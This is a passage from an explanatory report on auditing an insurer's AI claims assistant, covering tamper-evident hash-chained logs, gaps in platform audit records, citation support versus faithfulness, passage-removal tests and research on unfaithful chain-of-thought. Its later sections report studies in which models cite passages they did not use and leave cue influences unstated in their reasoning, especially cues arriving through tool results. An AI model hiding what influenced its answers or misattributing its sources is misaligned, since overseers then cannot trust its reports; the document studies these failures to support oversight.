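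The other parts of the system need versions too. Even if the insurer pins the drafting model, replacing the embedding model may change how the search ranks the clauses. Pinning also stops working when the provider retires the model. An insurer that has archived an open-weight model should also keep the software that runs it and record the type of chip it used.

### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. One protection uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, any change to the data gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share one. A hash chain includes each fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

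$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,\text{record}_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy version calculates each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the record, and keeping the last two digits. The starting value is 1. The first record contains 30, for the limit in the retrieved clause. The second contains 12, for the model version, and the third contains 45, for the days in the draft.

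| Record | Original chain | After changing 30 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | 1 × 7 + 30 = **37** | 1 × 7 + 60 = **67** |
| Model | 37 × 7 + 12 = 271, so **71** | 67 × 7 + 12 = 481, so **81** |
| Draft | 71 × 7 + 45 = 542, so **42** | 81 × 7 + 45 = 612, so **12** |

If somebody later changes the 30 to 60 to hide the mistake, the recalculated hashes no longer match the stored ones. Deleting the model record also breaks the chain, because the draft record would then give 37 × 7 + 45 = 304, or 04, instead of 42. (The toy function is easy to cheat, unlike SHA-256.)

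Two kinds of tampering can go undetected if the insurer checks only the chain itself. Someone who removes the newest record leaves a shorter chain that still verifies. Someone who controls the storage can change a record and recalculate every hash after it. To expose both, the insurer can send the latest hash at regular intervals to a party its own staff cannot influence, such as an independent timestamping service. If the outside party holds 42 and the insurer's log now ends in 12, somebody has altered the log.

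In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured how long such a chain takes to record and check events in a small open-source program. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 needed to add it to an ordinary list. A call to a model usually takes at least tens of thousands of microseconds, so users would not notice the delay. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, 500 of each kind, and the program detected every change.

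The mathematics of the chain implies a perfect score, so the result mainly confirms that the code works. Nakrani tested his own program, and the trials did not include an attacker who recalculates the chain. The program also assumes that someone recorded the events honestly.

AuditWeave's links between events may be as useful to the insurer as its hashes. Each event points to those it depends on, so a reviewer can start with the refusal and work back to the draft, the search and the source document. An event can store a document's hash instead of its text. The insurer can then prove exactly which file the assistant used, as long as it has kept the file.

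### Events that never reached the log

If the application never writes the clause record, the toy chain starts with the model record and gives 19, then 78, and it still checks as valid. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of this weakness in software that ran an AI agent and logged its own activity. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the software's own log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28.

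A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar effect in 2025. Copilot sometimes used a file to answer a request, but the audit record did not mention the file. Pistachio, the security firm that reported the fault in July of that year, explains in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that the omission could happen by accident as well as on purpose. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, had described the problem at a conference in August 2024. Microsoft completed its fix in August 2025, and a test in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* found that the file references now appeared.

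Microsoft told Pistachio that it had no plans to notify customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. It first said that it issues CVEs when customers need to act, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically. It later added that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even if customers did not need to act, but the promise did not cover this flaw because of its lower rating.

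Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for software updates, because customers had nothing to install, but it does not help customers who rely on old logs. An insurer investigating a letter from early 2025 might see no reference to the policy wording and conclude that Copilot had not used it. The insurer would have known this conclusion was unsafe only if somebody else had told it about the fault. A hash chain over the log would not have revealed the fault, since nobody had altered a record.

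Microsoft's logging has had other gaps. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, tested a Microsoft product for building agents. In August and September 2025, the log failed to record four kinds of administrative change that it should have recorded, including switching off an agent's conversation logging. Microsoft fixed all four in October, but by November two were again missing from the log in some or all tests. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring tools, but others can easily repeat the test by carrying out a known action, waiting a day and checking whether it appears in the log.

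The insurer could run such a test every month and after major updates. It could also compare records from different systems. If the postal system sent 412 claim letters in a week and the assistant's log has 405 approved drafts, somebody should account for the other seven. The insurer could also check its log against the provider's bill, which counts requests independently. A stricter option is to withhold each draft until the system confirms that its record is saved, though a fault in the log would then stop the claims team from working.

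### What the hosting platforms record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the controls on four platforms, based mostly on documentation from 22 May 2026. All four return the number of tokens each request used, but they differ more in their other records.

| Platform | Activity records | Reasoning text that customers can obtain | Signed reasoning or tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests linked to an account | Full, summarised or none, depending on the setting | Reasoning |
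| OpenAI | Audit logs through an administration interface | Summaries only | No |
| Google Vertex AI | Administrative log always on; data-access log enabled separately | Full in the web console, but not through the programming interface | Reasoning and tool calls |
| AWS Bedrock | Account activity in a service called CloudTrail | Depends on the model's developer | None of its own |

The signatures let a provider check that reasoning or a tool call sent back to its service is unaltered, but they do not give an outside auditor independent proof of where the material came from. All four platforms can also link answers to retrieved sources, but a citation is a poor substitute for the saved chunk because, as Ansari notes, a model writes the citations and the links are not tamper-evident.

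Providers keep some prompts and responses, mainly to detect misuse. OpenAI's default period is 30 days, so its copy of a request from 3 March would normally expire on 2 April. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Customers with an approved zero-retention arrangement can't count on OpenAI having a copy at all. For models from other developers, Google can write full requests and responses to a database that the customer owns, but only if the customer uses a regional service address. Test results can also disappear. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, a tool for testing models, to close on 30 November 2026.

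According to Microsoft's documentation, a Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record can show file names and model versions, whether a policy blocked access to a file, whether Copilot detected planted instructions in it, and which version of an agent handled the request. The record identifies the prompt and response only by number, so an investigator has to match it with the text stored in the user's mailbox.

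Ansari rates most of these controls as commercially available, but warns that availability is a poor guide to how well they resist someone trying to defeat them. A deployer that wants to hide a decision could leave optional logs off or send requests through another account. Even an honest deployer will find that no platform in the comparison supplies everything in the insurer's table by default. When the insurer runs its own retrieval, it should itself save the assembled input and the response.

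### Agents that take many actions

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as looking up a policy, checking a date, writing a letter and sending it. A record of only the request and the final letter would miss most of what the agent did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) recommends a chain of entries from the source data through each decision and action to its effect, with one entry for every handoff between agents.

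The record should also show who was responsible for each action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it accessed, the operation, the result of any policy check and the time. The system should write each entry when the action happens, because an agent that crashes halfway may never produce a summary. The paper also raises the question of whether logs remain complete under heavy load. A hash chain will not reveal entries lost this way.

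*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends making a record whenever information passes from one stage to another. One such stage is compaction, in which the software replaces an agent's history with a summary because it has grown too long. Suppose the insurer told its agent at the start to use the policy wording in force on the date of loss. If compaction after the tenth step omits that instruction from the summary, the agent may stop following it at the eleventh. The log should show which instructions each summary kept and point to the full history.

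The paper cites measurements of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for a hash-chained log. At that rate, logging a task with 1,000 events adds less than a twentieth of a second and takes about half a megabyte. A million such tasks would need about half a terabyte a day. These figures cover only identifiers and hashes, which point to documents and conversations that usually take far more space.

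### Keeping enough without keeping everything

The record that would settle the insurer's dispute contains a customer's name, address and claim history, and the dates when the home was empty, which a burglar could use. It also shows how quickly handler 217 approves drafts, so a manager could use it to monitor staff. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal content as possible, preferring metadata to raw text, and logging who reads the log. They also warn against using audit trails as an excuse for surveillance.

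Full records can also create work in lawsuits. According to a law firm cited by Office 365 for IT Pros, if a log shows that Copilot opened a file, the other side may ask to see that file, even if it had little influence on the answer.

But metadata alone would often leave a dispute like this one unresolved. If the insurer keeps only a hash of the assembled input, it can later confirm that a document somebody produces matches the hash, but it can't recover the input itself. Policy wordings contain no personal data, so the insurer can archive every version in full and record which version each request used. It then needs to protect only the parts about the customer, mainly the request, the tool results and the letter.

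The insurer can keep that text in a separate encrypted store and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete a customer's text without breaking the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a similar design that lets an auditor see one event's contents without seeing the rest. Someone could still work out a short item, such as a policy number, from its hash by hashing every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the item before hashing prevents this, as long as the insurer keeps the value secret and deletes it along with the text.

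The insurer still has to decide how long to keep the text. The AI Act's six-month minimum, where it applies, may be too short, since customers in England usually have six years to sue over a contract. Keeping every conversation for six years in case of a lawsuit would be hard to justify under privacy law. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for claims that the insurer refuses or a customer disputes, and to delete routine drafts much sooner. But the insurer has to decide which records to keep before it deletes the rest, and some customers complain after that.

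## Checking whether cited sources support and shaped an answer

Suppose the letter of 3 March contains this sentence: "Your policy excludes water damage in homes left empty for more than 30 days [clause 4]." The insurer can look up clause 4 to check that it exists and read it to check that it supports the sentence, but neither check shows whether the clause influenced what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

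### Existence and support

The best-known failures are citations to sources that do not exist. In 2023, a US judge penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. A public database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) now lists over 2,000 rulings from around the world in cases where somebody relied on material that an AI had made up. The insurer can prevent this kind of error quite easily by having its application reject any citation to a chunk that was not in the model's input.

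Checking that a cited source exists does not show that it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations from AI agents answering biomedical questions. Only about 0.7% of the identifiers were fabricated, but 15.9% of the real ones led to papers that did not support the claim.

Two measures summarise support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. For example, a short draft might make four claims:

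| Claim | Cited passage | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy excludes water damage in homes empty for more than 30 days | Clause 4, version 3 | Yes |
| The home had been empty for 45 days | Handler's notes | Yes |
| The pipe burst on 10 February | Clause 4, version 3 | No |
| The customer can complain to the ombudsman | None | No citation |

Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%.

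Both figures are easy to inflate. If the draft also repeated six facts from the handler's request, each with a correct citation, precision would rise to 8/9 (89%) and recall to 8/10 (80%), but the original faults would remain. Wallat and colleagues warn that such low-value citations can skew an evaluation. Neither score measures whether the source was the right one to use. Version 3 supports the first claim, but it did not apply to a loss on 10 February.

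### Error rates in professional tools

Most of the evidence on professional products comes from legal research. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an early Stanford evaluation in which commercial tools, some marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those products have since changed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) tested the survey tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. In many of the errors, the tools cited real statutes that did not support the answer. For instance, when asked which states can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, Westlaw AI cited laws about deducting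 child support.

The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled over six months, also had errors. The researchers checked 181 "yes" answers from their own tool, STARA, that had been marked wrong, and found that 135 were right. This raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The commercial tools did not get the same full correction, so their scores may be a little too low. But in a smaller check of three questions, only 5 of the 47 Westlaw "yes" answers marked wrong were right, so errors in the key probably explain little of its poor result. Westlaw also limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it, which may have lowered its score.

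These figures measure wrong answers rather than wrong citations, and they can't be compared directly with the earlier 17% to 33%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, for example, scored four products on 200 legal research questions and did assess whether sources supported the answers. However, it did not include the market leaders, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

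Outside law, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by leading commercial systems were fabricated. It also describes a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On a harder set of tasks in 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Deployers should therefore be wary of a single advertised accuracy figure and test the product on their own documents.

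### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

A model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. If many home policies have a 30-day limit, the insurer's model could produce "30 days" from memory and cite clause 4 because it contains the same words. The letter would look identical to one that drew on the clause.

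Wallat and colleagues looked for this in Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG. After the model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages, they copied a few words of its answer to the end of a different passage and asked again. They counted only cases where the model repeated those words. It cited the altered passage 12% of the time when they chose the passage at random, 57% when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

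Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without the planted words. The comparison showed that figures like the 55% are unreliable. In their version of that condition, the model cited the altered passages 79% to 90% of the time, but it had already cited all of them before the words were planted.

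After the researchers planted words in relevant passages that the model had not cited, it cited those passages in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The comparison rate was zero. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

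Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse.

These tests show that citations can follow matching words, but they don't show that the answers came from memory. The Batman model may well have read the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the planted words were in the cartoon passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions.

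Research on a model's internal activity gives some support to the word-matching account. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on single-fact questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of this activity between the runs. Citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The model therefore seems to cite through a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer, though the study tested one small model on one simple type of question.

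In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where answers come from. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, and one that gave the original value had relied on memory. Across six open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. Within the Qwen family the rate generally rose with model size, but the largest model tested had about 15 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in the much larger models that many deployers use.

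Software that checks support usually estimates whether one text implies another. In the tests, it was no better than guessing at telling claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That makes sense for ordinary use, but in these tests the cited passages no longer contained the original value, so the checker probably also missed the changed figure. It could likewise miss the difference between 30 days and 60 days, so the insurer should compare numbers with ordinary code.

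### The removal test

The simplest way to test whether a cited passage influenced an answer is to delete the passage from the saved input and run the request again. Suppose the assistant refuses the claim in 18 of 20 runs with clause 4 and in 17 of 20 without it. A difference of one run is little sign that the clause caused the refusal.

But 20 runs of each version are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −17 to +27 percentage points, so the clause could still have a substantial effect. Reducing the margin of error to five points either way would take roughly 330 runs of each version. Large effects need far fewer runs. If the assistant refused in only 2 of 20 runs without the clause, the insurer could be confident that removing it made a difference.

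The runs should use the assistant's normal temperature, because repeats at temperature zero would add little information. The insurer should also try removing an unrelated passage of similar length, since any change to the input can alter the output.

Redundant passages can mislead the test. Suppose the application sends several chunks, and a claims guide repeats the 30-day limit. The results might look like this:

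| Passages left in the input | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Clause and guide | 18 |
| Guide only | 17 |
| Clause only | 18 |
| Neither | 3 |

Someone who removed one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they account for most of the refusals. If the assistant still refused in 17 runs with both removed, the limit would have to come from somewhere else, such as the system prompt or the model's training.

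Replacing the figure avoids some of this difficulty. The insurer could change "30" to "37" in every passage. The home was empty for 45 days, so the draft should still be a refusal, but it should now give the limit as 37 days. If it still gives 30, the model used its memory or the insurer missed a copy. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

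The new figure should also be plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, one Qwen model answered from memory rather than the document in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. Replacing a figure therefore shows how the model responds to an altered document, which may differ slightly from how it used the real one.

### Removing many combinations

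Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extend the removal test to many passages at once. Their method keeps or removes each source at random, with equal probability, and calculates how likely the model would be to write the original statement from what remains. A source can be a document or a single sentence. After repeating this for different combinations, the method fits a simple formula to the results:

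$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jv_j$$

Here *d* is the number of sources, and *v*ⱼ is 1 if source *j* stays in and 0 if it is removed. The probability of the original statement is *f*(*v*), and the left side converts it to a scale without upper or lower limits. The constant *b* is the estimate with no sources. The weight *w*ⱼ is the attribution score of source *j*, and a high score means including the source makes the statement more likely.

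The method chooses the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-b-\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jv_{ij}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of combinations, *y*ᵢ is the converted probability for combination *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. As a result, 32 combinations were enough in one example with 98 sentences. Attribution still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although the calculations can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the answer. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes approximations that need less computation because they use a smaller model, but their scores match the original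 model's behaviour less closely.

Removing random combinations of passages can reveal some redundancy that removing one passage at a time misses. Suppose the probability of "30 days" is 95% with both the clause and the guide, 94% with only one of them, and 10% with neither. On the converted scale these are 2.94, 2.75 and −2.20. Removing one passage lowers the score by only 0.19. Fitting the formula to all four combinations, without the penalty, gives each passage a weight of about 2.57, which shows that both matter.

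This advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. With five copies of the limit, a random combination leaves out all of them only once in 32 times on average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the formula may fail when many sources contain the same information. The method can also miss indirect influence. If one sentence of the letter gives the 30-day limit and the next says "we therefore refuse your claim", the method may find no source for the refusal, because it follows from the previous sentence. The insurer should run the method on the sentence that gives the limit.

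The method is useful for finding planted instructions, which it ranked as the most influential source more than 95% of the time in the researchers' tests. It seems much less useful for detecting when a model answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues ran it on one Qwen model with 64 combinations per claim, and it did no better than chance at telling these answers from ones based on the passages. They suggest this is because deleting a passage measures how much the passage raises the probability of a claim, which doesn't always show where the claim came from.

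The best signal in the comparison was how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed figure. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this signal identified the one from memory about 79% of the time on average. Even this was not accurate enough to flag claims automatically, because the signal mostly measured what the model already knew. For one model, 220 claims involved values it could produce without any passages, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of them.

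ContextCite and this signal both need the probabilities a model gives to particular words. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can obtain them, but providers of closed models generally do not supply everything these methods need. With a hosted model, the insurer can still remove or replace passages and count the results.

### Linking each claim to evidence

Some systems break an answer into separate claims and look for evidence for each one. A reviewer can then check the 30-day limit and the 45 days separately, without searching a whole document for both. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes such a system for finance. The system splits sentences into small claims, searches stored documents and agents' logs for evidence, and marks each claim as supported or unsupported. It applies a stricter check to numbers, covering their value, unit and scale.

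The preliminary tests covered a group of agents giving investment advice and a set of general questions answered from Wikipedia.

| Result | Investment advice | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims evaluated | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting source among the top five results | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims marked as supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average running time | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

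The tests show that the system can process thousands of claims and produce a link or a warning for each, but not how often its labels are right. The 87.4% is the share of claims that the system marked as supported, as judged by an AI model from the researchers' own company, Domyn. Saxena and colleagues did not calibrate that model against human reviewers or compare the system with alternatives. If 5% of the "supported" labels in the investment test were wrong, about 1,000 unsupported claims would have passed. An "unsupported" label may mean that the claim is false or that the search missed the evidence.

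The evidence in the investment test included material that the agents had generated themselves, so one agent's mistake could count as support for another's claim. And because the system searches for evidence after the answer exists, its links show what agrees with a claim rather than what produced it.

Claim-level links would still help the insurer, particularly if they point to an exact sentence and a dated version. For each policy limit in a draft, ordinary code could check that the figure appears in the cited clause and that the cited version applied on the date of loss. On 3 March, the 30-day limit would have passed the first check but failed the second, so the handler could have corrected the letter before sending it.

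## How far to trust a model's explanation of itself

Removing passages and swapping figures can take dozens of runs, so a manager at the insurer might try the quicker option of asking the assistant why it refused the claim. If the manager pastes the letter of 3 March into a new conversation in April, the assistant might reply that the home had been empty for 45 days, over the 30-day limit in clause 4. The reply is sensible, but the model has no record of the calculations that produced the letter. It works out a likely reason from the letter, as a colleague who had never seen the claim could. The manager can test this by pasting in a letter that a handler wrote without the assistant, which the model will probably explain just as readily.

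An explanation requested after a model has written a letter cannot have influenced that letter. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its final answer and takes in as input while writing that answer, so a sentence such as "the limit is 30 days, so the exclusion applies" can affect the letter that follows, though it need not. Many providers withhold the chain of thought and return a reasoning summary, a shorter version that another model may have written. Someone who reads only the summary has to trust that it represents the chain of thought and that the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer.

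A model's explanation can also depend on when someone asks for it. According to OpenAI's documentation, its GPT-5.6 models are given any available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, while older models are not. A handler who asks for reasons straight after the draft may therefore get a reply based partly on the original chain of thought, but the manager who starts a new conversation in April will not.

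### What providers let customers read

Published comparisons differ on which providers return the full reasoning, and they go out of date quickly. According to Ansari's comparison, Anthropic's platform offered full reasoning text as an option in May. By November, Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* stated that no setting returned it. The table below uses documentation from November for Anthropic and OpenAI, and from September for Google.

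| Models | Full chain of thought | Summary | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and other recent Anthropic models | Not returned | On request | No reasoning text |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Not returned | Yes, with more detail in the first few lines | Summary |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Not returned | On request | No reasoning text |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | Not returned | On request | No reasoning text |
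| Open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss | Available to whoever runs the model | Not needed | Depends on the software |

Anthropic summarises a model's reasoning with a different model from the one the customer chose. Customers pay for the full reasoning even if they receive none of it.

Providers have a commercial reason to withhold the text of a model's reasoning. A competitor could use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives this as the reason for limiting how customers can edit a conversation around a piece of reasoning. OpenAI also cites distillation as a reason for discarding earlier reasoning when a customer switches model families mid-conversation.

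Anthropic's responses include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which customers send back so that the model can continue from it. The insurer could save this copy in its audit trail, but it would need Anthropic's help to read it. It also can't reliably get the reasoning by telling the model to write it out in the reply, because Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse. Asking for the clauses and facts that support refusing a claim is a more ordinary request and should still work.

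An insurer that runs an open-weight model in-house can log all of its reasoning text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing this text to end users, though it may help researchers. It also makes sense to leave the text out of claims letters, since it may contain guesses that the model later dropped.

### Summaries that came back empty

A deployer that asks for summaries of a model's reasoning will not always receive them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (August 2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess each case and predict whether the court would find a violation. The reasoning summary was empty in 50% of cases when the prompt contained only basic instructions, 20% when it set out an expert's steps, and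 7% when it used a strategy that the model had drawn from the court's official guide.

The model still used an average of 1,709 to 3,550 reasoning tokens per case, depending on the prompt, compared with 963 to 1,341 tokens in the visible assessment. An empty summary therefore doesn't show how much the model reasoned.

Some gaps may come from faults in the service. A user reported in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that one summary setting had worked with GPT-5.2 for several weeks and then stopped. Developers' code must always handle missing or empty summaries, according to Google's Japanese documentation page *Gemini の思考*. The insurer's log should distinguish "not requested" from "requested but empty" and include the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI and Google both report.

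Three law students graded the visible assessments, not the summaries, which Raina and colleagues called "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest". The expert's steps raised the average comprehensiveness score from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 but did not improve the predictions. The model was right in 77% of cases with the steps and 82% without them, a difference of one case out of 22. Predicting "violation" every time would also have been right in 77% of cases. The insurer's handlers should therefore be careful not to treat a thorough-looking explanation as a sign that the refusal is correct.

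### The hint experiment

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers plant an influence that they can detect. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with an added cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue:

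$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all answers that changed to match the cue}}$$

If 200 answers change and 80 of them acknowledge the cue, measured faithfulness is 40%. Questions whose answers stayed the same do not count, because there was no visible influence to acknowledge.

The measure is somewhat noisy because a model's answers can vary between runs even without a cue. If 20 of the 200 answers would have changed anyway, and none of those 20 mention the cue, then 80 of the 180 answers that the cue did change mention it, or 44%. More importantly, the experiment tests only the influence the researchers planted. A model that acknowledges the professor every time could still leave out other influences.

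In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The measured rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young also quotes the 2025 results that made this problem well known, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, though both models are now old.

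The type of cue made a large difference. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the models acknowledged it in 53.9% of changed answers, compared with only 35.5% when it was an earlier answer the model had supposedly given. The insurer's files could easily contain a similar cue, such as an earlier draft refusing the same claim. If the model followed that draft, its reasoning might never mention it.

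### The rate depends on who is counting

The range from 39.7% to 89.9% comes from one method of judging the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then sent the remaining cases to a panel of three AI models. In the third and strictest, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the cue as a reason for the answer.

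| Model | Phrase search | Search plus AI panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method but seventh when Claude was the judge. Most disagreements were over reasoning that mentions a cue without relying on it. For example, a model might write "the professor suggests B, but I should check" and then give an unrelated argument for B. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may decide that the professor's opinion played no part in the stated argument. For the professor cue, the panel method accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted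 only two that the panel method rejected.

Young does not claim that any of these methods gives the correct rate. The looser standard may be enough for a reviewer at the insurer, who only needs to see the earlier draft mentioned to know that it is worth checking. Telling a customer why the assistant reached a result is a stronger claim, so the stricter standard suits it better.

A model's final answer usually discloses less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used keywords to search 10,506 changed answers from the same experiment.

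| Where the cue's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Young suggests that training may have led models to leave these influences out of their answers, but part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The reasoning typically ran to thousands of tokens, so it had far more chances than the answer to include a keyword. Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", are also common in reasoning unrelated to the cue. Either way, an insurer that saves only the final letter will miss many influences that the chain of thought would have shown.

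### Influences that arrive in documents

In an assistant like the insurer's, an influence is more likely to come from an email, a claims file or a stored memory than from a remark by the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The cues revealed a person's preferences, for example that the person was politically liberal or conservative. In one scenario, the model answered a question about a county board's vote on resettling refugees.

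The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of someone's emails. They also compared a plain summary of the preference with raw material from which the model had to infer it. They checked whether the chain of thought contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than checking for a mention of the cue.

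All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They all also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. A second AI judge gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main findings.

The researchers also calculated how often an answer follows a cue without any stated decision to do so:

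$$\text{unstated influence}=\text{share of answers that follow the cue}\times(1-\text{share of those that state it})$$

If half of an assistant's drafts follow a cue and 40% of those state the decision to follow it, then 30% of all drafts (0.5 × 0.6) follow the cue without stating that decision. Even a reviewer who read every chain of thought would not find the decision stated in those drafts.

Changing the system prompt was not a reliable fix. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unstated influence between user messages and tool results in only seven of the 15 models. For the Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated influence rose for user messages rather than falling for tool results. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

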